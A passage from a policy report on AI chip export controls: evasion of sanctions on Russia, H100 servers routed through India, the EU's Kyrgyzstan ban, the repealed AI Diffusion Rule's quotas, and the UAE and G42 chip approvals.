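Emlinger and Lefebvre estimated that Russian import prices rose by 13 percent on average after the invasion, but by 122 percent for high-priority goods from countries without sanctions. For those goods, exporters charged about 45 percent more before freight and insurance, and freight and insurance raised the ratio of the delivered price to the exporter's price by about 54 percent (1.45 × 1.54 ≈ 2.2). The economists attributed the exporters' increase mainly to higher profit margins, because sellers in neutral countries no longer had Western competitors.

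Other measures give very different numbers. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin and colleagues found that Western-branded goods had become about 25 percent more expensive relative to neutral brands of the same product. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimated that Russia paid China around four times as much as China's other customers did for high-priority goods in 2025, a premium of about 300 percent. But when they compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with world prices, the premium was below 50 percent for most of the war.

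All these studies calculate price by dividing the value of a shipment by its quantity. If Russia starts buying better machines within the same customs code, the calculated price rises even though nobody is charging extra. Russia was also paying China a premium in 2021, before the sanctions. The 300 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the controls cost, though every study finds some increase.

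The effect of a higher price depends on the buyer. A missile factory that needs a modest number of chips can pay double and keep operating, but the same markup could determine whether a company goes ahead with a large AI data centre, which needs thousands of the most expensive chips on the market.

### AI servers shipped through India

AI hardware appears in the same kind of trade data. The Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The shipments were worth $300 million, more than 20 times the value of all the shipments to China that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

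The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, which hold eight AI processors each. Bloomberg had specifications for 998 of them, all with Nvidia H100s. If every slot was full, those servers contained nearly 8,000 H100s.

Indian import records show 1,407 servers of this model arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024. Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers bound for Russia listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Two Russian trading companies imported the servers, but that doesn't establish who used them.

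Bloomberg described the exports as perfectly legal. Shreya, Malaysia's trade ministry and the Malaysian prime minister's office did not respond to requests for comment. Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and ran a strict compliance programme. Nvidia said it worked with partners to ensure that sales followed export controls, and acted on any violations it found.

Under American rules, re-exporting an H100 server from India to Russia still requires a licence.

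India treats only United Nations sanctions as binding and has refused to adopt US or EU sanctions. Russia can veto any UN sanctions against itself. According to Euromaidan Press' *Bloomberg* (2024), India has called for an end to the war in Ukraine and respect for territorial integrity, but has not openly condemned Russia and has kept economic ties with Moscow. Lin and colleagues reported that by October 2024 India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China.

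India requires exporters to get a licence for many dual-use items, which it includes on a list of sensitive goods called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). It also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common lists of such items. But India uses these controls to serve its own policy, which is to keep trading with Russia.

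Washington has continued to treat India as a partner. BIS put India in Country Group A:5, its list of favoured destinations, in 2018, and did not name it among the five countries it singled out for diversion risk in November 2026. India also has a border dispute and a long rivalry with China, so its tolerance of sales to Russia is weak evidence of how it would treat sales to China. Despite the shipments that C4ADS traced, no court or government is publicly known to have established that an operation moved AI chips to China through India.

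### Pressure on traders, routes and banks

Western governments began by blacklisting individual traders. In February 2024 BIS added 30 organisations outside Russia to the Entity List over transshipment and evasion. BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) lists 16 in Turkey, eight in China, four in the Emirates, two in Kyrgyzstan and one each in India and South Korea, with two counted in more than one country. The EU has kept adding names. According to EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, its April 2026 package listed 60 organisations for supporting Russia's military industry or evading sanctions, 28 of them in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and Thailand.

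Traders are easy to replace, though. *Decision to leave* found that 23 percent of Western-branded imports after the sanctions came through new routes, meaning combinations of brand, product and exporting country that had not appeared before. About 69 percent of importing firms used at least one new route. Many new firms had entered the business, where a single official distributor used to dominate imports of each brand.

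In October 2026 the EU targeted the Russian side of the trade, listing 826 companies that supply Russia's arms makers and 743 of their chief executives, according to The Brussels Times' *Largest EU sanctions package yet adds 1,569 to Russia military blacklist*. Days later it listed another three people and nine organisations over imports of sanctioned goods and other sanctions evasion (Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026)).

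Closing a route seems to have worked better. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia to other countries, and that June it extended the ban to industrial goods. In 2023 missing dual-use trade fell relative to goods without sanctions. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov concluded that the ban had meaningfully restricted the practice but not ended it. The ban also burdens landlocked countries such as Kyrgyzstan, which have few other ways to bring in European goods.

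Governments also tried written promises from buyers. In 2023 BIS advised exporters to get signed certificates from customers in countries outside the sanctions coalition before shipping high-priority goods (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia*, 2023). Since March 2024 EU law has gone further, requiring exporters of the most sensitive goods to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. The clause binds the first buyer but gives the exporter little control over later owners, and the growth of EU exports to Kyrgyzstan through 2025 suggests that it did little to deter determined resellers.

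Banks have more to lose than small traders do. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order authorising sanctions on foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. These secondary sanctions punish a foreign company for dealing with the target even if no American party is involved. A bank in Istanbul or Shanghai that lost access to dollar payments would lose far more money than it could earn from one customer's shipments.

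The order probably reduced trade. Russian imports fell in 2024 despite strong domestic demand, and EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) attributed this to problems with payments through third countries, which the American orders had made worse. That finding covers all imports, but for high-priority goods from China, Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid. Banks may have refused payments instead of charging more for the risk, or dealers in the most sensitive goods may have already found other ways to pay.

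There is better evidence that banks' ordinary checks matter. With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises payment and another bank confirms it, and both have to investigate their customers. Chupilkin and colleagues found that suspicious exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose much less for products usually sold with such letters. Their data end in December 2023, so the new order cannot explain the difference.

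### Kyrgyzstan and the EU's first country ban

The EU tried diplomacy before it restricted sales to a whole country. Its sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, went to Kyrgyzstan in February 2026 and said that European metalworking machines and radio equipment were entering the country only for re-export to Russia, according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* (2026). In the first ten months of 2025, EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan were nearly 800 percent above their pre-invasion level, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia had grown by about 1,200 percent. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* quoted a draft in which EU officials complained that repeated talks had not led to effective controls.

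On 23 April 2026 the EU banned exports of CNC machines and radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The ban was the first use of a power the EU created in 2023 as a last resort. The EU does not have to prove that anyone broke the rules on purpose, and the law firm Kinstellar (2026) pointed out that the EU could apply the same analysis of trade data to other countries.

Daniyar Amangeldiev, Kyrgyzstan's first deputy cabinet chair, had warned that such a step would damage the country's image. The Financial Times reported that Kyrgyzstan planned to sue, but Amangeldiev told the Russian investigative outlet The Insider that this was a misunderstanding and that the authorities were ready to act against companies supplying Russia with sanctioned goods (*EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*). The Kremlin's spokesman defended the re-exports, saying Kyrgyzstan was legitimately pursuing its own interests.

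The EU started with Kyrgyzstan, where a ban cost its exporters little. Brookings described the suspicious exports to the region as a rounding error for German and Italian exporters, yet the ban needed the consent of all 27 EU members. A similar ban on Turkey would cost European manufacturers much more. A ban on Malaysia would also be expensive for American chip companies, because much of the demand there comes from data centres that have nothing to do with smuggling.

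## The AI Diffusion Rule: quotas for the countries in the middle

The EU restricted sales to Kyrgyzstan only after trade figures had shown years of suspicious exports. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to limit leakage in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set a quota of advanced chips for most of the world's countries. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule might be the most ambitious use of technology for statecraft in modern history.

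Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas were never tested.

### Three tiers of countries

Under the rule, an exporter needed a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world. BIS made exceptions based on the buyer's location and ownership.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said their governments had taken measures against diversion, and that companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could generally get chips without a licence if they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent companies from outside the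 tier enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so a Swiss-owned company in Germany did not qualify.

The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, and the existing restrictions on them stayed in place.

Every other country was in the middle tier. That put Poland, Israel and Switzerland in the same category as Malaysia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The middle tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. It also included India, although BIS had counted India among its favoured destinations since 2018. Of the four European neutrals that the United States courted during the Cold War, Sweden and Finland were in the top tier. Switzerland, which had once received more American licensing benefits than Sweden, was in the middle tier.

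### What a middle-tier country could buy

BIS planned to approve most licence applications for a middle-tier country until the country had used up its allocation, and to refuse them after that. The default allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation was worth:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the total. India had the same allocation as Malta. A government that assured Washington it would protect the chips could get up to double the allocation, or the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Washington had offered countries outside CoCom a similar bargain in the 1980s, rewarding them with easier licensing.

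A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s (26,900,000 ÷ 15,800). The seller had to ship to the final owner without using a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that its purchases from all sellers stayed within the limit. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national quota, so these chips came on top of it. Thirty buyers in one country who each used their full allowance in one year would together have received more than the country's three-year quota.

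Companies that wanted to build large data centres could apply to become approved operators, or "validated end users", under one of two schemes. The global scheme was open to companies based in the top tier. A single approval let them build anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all middle-tier countries.

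Companies from the middle tier could also apply to the national scheme. Each approved company got its own allocation in each country where it operated, rising every quarter until the start of 2027. BIS set these amounts to lag about a year behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
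| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with full credit for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator, per company and country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Approved operators' chips did not count towards the host country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times its host country's default allocation, and several such companies could have operated in the same country. So the default allocation of 50,000, which got most of the attention, mainly limited buyers that had not accepted American security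 conditions. Those conditions included a strict US government standard for cloud security and checks on staff and suppliers. Applicants also had to disclose their ties to the governments and armies of bottom-tier countries.

### How a quota limits leakage

A quota limits how many chips can be smuggled out of a country even when customs officers fail to find them, because nobody can divert more chips than the country has received. Suppose that Malaysia imported 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences and its own companies used 40,000 of them. At most 10,000 could then go on to China. Without a quota, a reseller could order more chips to replace the diverted ones. Under a quota, each diverted chip would leave one fewer for local buyers, who would then have a reason to want their government to stop the smuggling.

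The known cases suggest that the quotas were too large to stop most individual diversions. The rack of 72 Blackwell chips Gigabyte sold to a Malaysian customer would have fitted easily within one buyer's small-order allowance. The nearly 8,000 H100s that an Indian drug company apparently sent to Russia would have used 16 percent of India's quota. The 2,304 Blackwell chips that a Chinese start-up used in Indonesia exceeded the small-order allowance, but even if each had counted as three H100s, they would have used only about 14 percent of Indonesia's quota. In that case the licence application might have mattered more than the quota, because BIS could have asked who would use the chips.

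The quotas would have done even less to limit the total, because more than 100 countries were in the middle tier and their default allocations added up to over five million H100s. Traders supplying Russia opened new routes within two to four months, and traders supplying China could likewise have switched to another country when one had used up its quota.

The rule also stopped counting chips towards a country's allocation once they were lost, broken or resold. BIS presumably meant to let buyers replace old equipment, but unless someone checked the reports, a company could have listed diverted chips as lost and made room for more.

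### What supporters expected from it

BIS wanted the quotas to limit diversion, and wrote that they would also encourage companies to meet the conditions for approved status. It offered governments a larger allocation in return for security commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the whole AI market. This approach only works if the chips are scarce, since a buyer that can get as many as it wants has little reason to accept inspections.

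Later events support part of this argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Washington had required licences for chips going to both countries since 2023, so it could bargain over them without a quota. It did not enforce a licence requirement for ordinary buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia between May 2025 and November 2026. The worldwide licence requirement would therefore probably have given Washington more leverage than the exact size of the quotas.

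The AI developer Anthropic argued in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the rule was essential for curbing chip smuggling and winning the competition with China, and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so tighter limits on their computing power would help its business.

BIS also wanted the largest data centres to stay in allied territory. Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy and use without repeating the training. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Approved operators also needed special permission to train such models outside the top tier, though people elsewhere could still use the finished models over a network. BIS admitted that some risk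 of theft remained even at an approved company in an allied country.

### What critics objected to

Countries outside the top tier strongly opposed the tier system, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule had split the EU's single market in two. In May 2025, the European Commission welcomed the rule's withdrawal and said the rule would have harmed American relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits, and called these countries an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

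This objection has the strongest support, because the rule began to damage relations before anyone had to comply with it. The benefit of putting Poland or Switzerland in the middle tier is harder to see. The known diversions of AI chips went mainly through Asia, and BIS could have required licences only for the riskiest countries, as it did in November 2026.

Companies complained about the paperwork. BIS had estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions, and that each type of form or record would take an hour and a half or less on average. The estimate left out the cost of bringing a data centre up to the security standard. The Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nobody can check either view against experience, since exporters never had to go through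 the process.

Nvidia and AMD, which both stood to lose sales, argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily rely on the United States for AI. His objection carries some weight because Microsoft stood to gain from parts of the rule. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) predicted that a few trusted American cloud companies, including Microsoft, would have easier access to chips abroad.

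Even so, a quota gives a country a reason to switch suppliers only if the country wants more chips than the quota allows and its companies can't get approval for more. Few countries were planning data centres on that scale in early 2025. Those that were, including the Gulf states, would also have needed a Chinese supplier with advanced chips to spare. Winter-Levy had judged a few weeks earlier that China could not meet its own needs. The argument is stronger for later years, because a government planning a decade of data centres has to consider whether Washington might shrink its allocation after 2027 and whether Huawei could by then fill the gap.

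### Eighteen months without a replacement

Commerce announced in May 2025, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, that it was dropping the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and, according to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), also cited diplomatic tension with countries relegated to second-tier status. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) explained that on the same day BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break American export rules. The warning made those chips legally riskier to use just as Commerce dropped a limit that might have pushed buyers towards Chinese chips.

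No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas, so there is no direct evidence of how much leakage they would have prevented, how many governments would have offered security commitments, or how many buyers would have turned to China.

Commerce had promised a simpler replacement, but the old rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. On paper, a seller still needed a licence to send a large batch of H100s to Warsaw. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the situation at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. One result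 was the confusion over the headquarters rule, which BIS cleared up only in May 2026.

BIS drafted a replacement, sent it for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft again regulated quantity, but by the size of each project. Tom's Hardware reported that orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have got quick approval, while buyers of more would have had to accept inspections by American officials. A company installing 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and that country's government would have had to give security assurances. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft, although BIS had submitted it for review as a final rule.

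The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exemption, the approved-operator schemes and the control on model weights. The replacement rule mainly concerns rented computing power. It also requires licences for most chips going to the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. All five had been in the middle tier, and they do not include Poland or Switzerland.

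## The United Arab Emirates: from suspected leak to approved buyer

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but it exempts the Emirati government, the country's main AI company (G42) and eight American firms. Three years earlier, American officials had suspected G42 of passing sensitive technology to China. In between, the UAE gave up Chinese suppliers, accepted security conditions, promised investment and fought beside the United States against Iran, and Washington released chips to it in stages.

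### Ties to both sides

G42 runs data centres, develops AI models and invests in other technology companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so a deal with G42 is close to a deal with the state.

By 2023 G42 was working with Microsoft and OpenAI while using servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. Confino (2023) reported in *‘We cannot work with both sides’* that G42 also owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI. The Wire China found further links to Chinese high-tech industries in corporate records. Biden administration officials pressed G42 to cut these ties, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2023). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company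 had always handled data carefully and that no sensitive information had leaked from its data centre link in the United States.

The UAE has a close military relationship with the United States. In September 2024 Washington named it a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India held at the time. But the Emirati government had also let a Chinese company build a port near Abu Dhabi, and in 2021 the Biden administration pressed the Emiratis to halt the work because American officials suspected it had a military purpose. After 2022, traders in the Emirates were among those who helped Russia get around Western sanctions.

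### Dropping Huawei

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, which lets Washington withhold them. Within weeks Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware because it could not work with both sides. Xiao also said that Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI. G42 therefore lost less by giving them up than it would have if Huawei had sold chips as good as Nvidia's, though Huawei has since offered its own AI chips in the Gulf.

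In 2024 G42 disposed of its ByteDance stake and its Huawei equipment, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Critics doubt that G42's break with China was complete. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites press reports that G42 had moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. If so, the UAE may have kept a financial interest in China that G42 no longer had. For chip security, though, who supplies and maintains the equipment in G42's data centres matters more than who owns ByteDance shares.

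Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave security assurances to both governments. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a positive development because it pushed out Huawei. Later that year the Biden administration approved a shipment of chips to a Microsoft facility in the UAE. The administration planned to bar China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions from using the site, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. An advantage of licensing each sale is that BIS can limit who uses the chips after delivery as well as who receives them.

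### A plan for 5 gigawatts and a licence for 35,000 chips

In May 2025, days after Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments agreed on a much larger plan to support a group of AI data centres with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. The Cipher Brief reported that, according to the White House, the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion".

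Under the preliminary agreement, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. American companies would run 400,000 of them, and G42 would get the other 100,000. In one year, G42 would have received twice as many chips as the number of H100s the Diffusion Rule's default quota allowed the whole country over three years, and its chips would have been more powerful than H100s.

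The chips were slow to arrive. American officials worried that China could gain access to them and debated whether to sell directly to a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. In October 2025, Washington reportedly approved billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE but none for G42.

In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as about three H100s, G42 could buy up to about 105,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country under ordinary licences, even with full credit for government assurances. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS said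 it would monitor.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimated that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million, 50 times the number Commerce had authorised for G42.

In February 2026 G42 published a plan for securing American chips throughout their use in its data centres, according to The National (2026). American and Emirati officials met in March to discuss export controls. Afterwards the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", which it said was already operational, and promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", Bloomberg Government reported in *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). By early July G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of unknown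 size.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS then removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and added it to A:5, the list of favoured partners.

For most countries, that move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept a special requirement for the UAE. A seller still needs a licence unless the company that finally receives the chips and all end users are on a list of approved buyers.

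The move to A:5 made more difference for other goods. Approved buyers can use an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to get certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. BIS approved some buyers for AI chips but not for STA.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
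| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investment firm | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS approves them | No | – |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Any company can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

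G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again to keep their approval. BIS did not define a US company, and the regulation itself does not contain this condition. Under the regulation, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

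The UAE still faces licence requirements, and the exceptions depend on BIS approving the recipient by name, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The firm pointed out that some news reports were wrong to describe AI chips and military goods as licence-free for the whole country. Latham & Watkins likewise explained that the UAE's improved country status does not by itself exempt AI chip exports from licensing. For example, a Dubai reseller that orders a single H100 server still needs a licence.

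The law firm Covington noted that the headquarters rule and the controls on uses for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction still apply to sales in the UAE, including sales to approved buyers.

Even so, the approvals covered the largest buyers. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. For the most powerful chips, the July rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November, it gave the UAE its own licence requirement and kept the exception for approved buyers.

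### Why Washington agreed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives several reasons for easing the controls: the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its status as a defence partner, its support for the American campaign against Iran and its promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in the United States.

The UAE had lobbied for easier access since the Biden administration, and *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes its eventual success to its role in the war. According to the report, the UAE first argued against the war but joined the fighting after Iranian drones hit the country. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of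 Hormuz. Emirati officials then went directly to the White House and pointed to India, whose trade status had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner. An American official said the UAE's conduct had shown that it was a reliable ally.

Better safeguards help explain how BIS could justify the change, but not why it came in July. G42's secure environment was already operating in the spring, when Washington still required licences. Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks complained in a letter that Commerce had published no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen, and asked for the text of any agreement with the UAE (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026)). When Washington offered neutral countries easier licensing during the Cold War, outsiders could at least compare each country's controls with a list of five conditions.

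Investment probably mattered throughout. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to follow through on its promises.

Sheikh Tahnoon also has business ties to President Trump's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently helped found. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX, which Tahnoon also oversees, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

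Kamlager-Dove said at a hearing that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the official reply that Trump's children manage the president's assets in a trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or with World Liberty executives. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote that Kessler had not said whether the Commerce Secretary had done so.

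No public evidence shows that the investment bought the chip approvals. G42 waited ten months after the deal for its first authorisation and received few chips before July 2026, which suggests that officials could still resist. But the delay does not rule out that the investment influenced the final decision. The war is the best-supported explanation for the timing, because BIS cited it openly and the Journal's sources described the lobbying that followed.

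### Could the chips reach China?

Commerce staff had advised against loosening the controls. The administration ignored their warnings, according to three former officials and two other people who spoke to Politico for *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. According to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Politico*, staff warned that outsiders could get into G42's poorly protected systems and that the company still used Huawei equipment and services. They also pointed to executives at G42's partner companies who had worked for, invested in or done business with Chinese technology firms.

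The claim about Huawei conflicts with the account that G42 had removed Huawei's equipment by 2024. The staff sent their advice in 2025, and no public inspection report shows which account is right. A company that replaces its Huawei servers may also still depend on Huawei in other parts of its network.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the UAE, unlike every other country in A:5, belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she called the country a leading hub for diverting controlled technology to the Middle East and China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove that it could keep a data centre secure.

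BIS had already responded to some of this when it issued the rule. It called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and said that a BIS export control officer stationed there works with local authorities. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He pointed to the company's safeguards and to an assurance agreement between the two governments. But both BIS and Core42 had an interest in defending the arrangement.

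The most serious public allegation against G42 concerns software. The Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* added that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use and that the UAE might not have broken any law. G42 denied the claims, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the report should slow American AI exports to the Gulf. If true, the allegation bears on whether G42 can be trusted with American technology, but it does not show that any chips leaked.

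No court or government is publicly known to have established that anyone diverted advanced AI chips from the UAE to China, and the shipments that C4ADS traced took other routes. But few chips had reached G42 by July 2026, so it had few to divert. Trade figures like those that exposed rerouting through Kyrgyzstan are also of little use for detecting it in the UAE. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

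Physically smuggling chips would also be a strange way for G42 itself to help China, because the company would risk losing access to far more chips than it could pass on. A reseller that is not on the approved list has less to lose, but BIS still requires a licence for its purchases. Renting Chinese customers remote access to the chips would have been easier to hide. Just Security warned in July that dropping G42's licences had removed the conditions that limited Chinese customers' remote use of its data centres. The November rule restored a limit on that use, and BIS had already written that being on the approved list does not override such controls.

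### Becoming an American company

Washington can use the April 2027 deadline to reconsider. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States, but declined to discuss specific corporate plans.

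An American owner could help with enforcement, because US officials would find it easier to demand G42's records and penalise its parent for violations, though the data centres would remain under Emirati control. American ownership would also make G42 less attractive to governments that buy computing power from it and want to keep their data out of foreign hands, because American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that this would "fatally compromise" G42's sales pitch.

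The UAE also has bargaining power. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft stands to gain if G42 succeeds. June Park, a political economist, expected Abu Dhabi to keep the approval without restructuring G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

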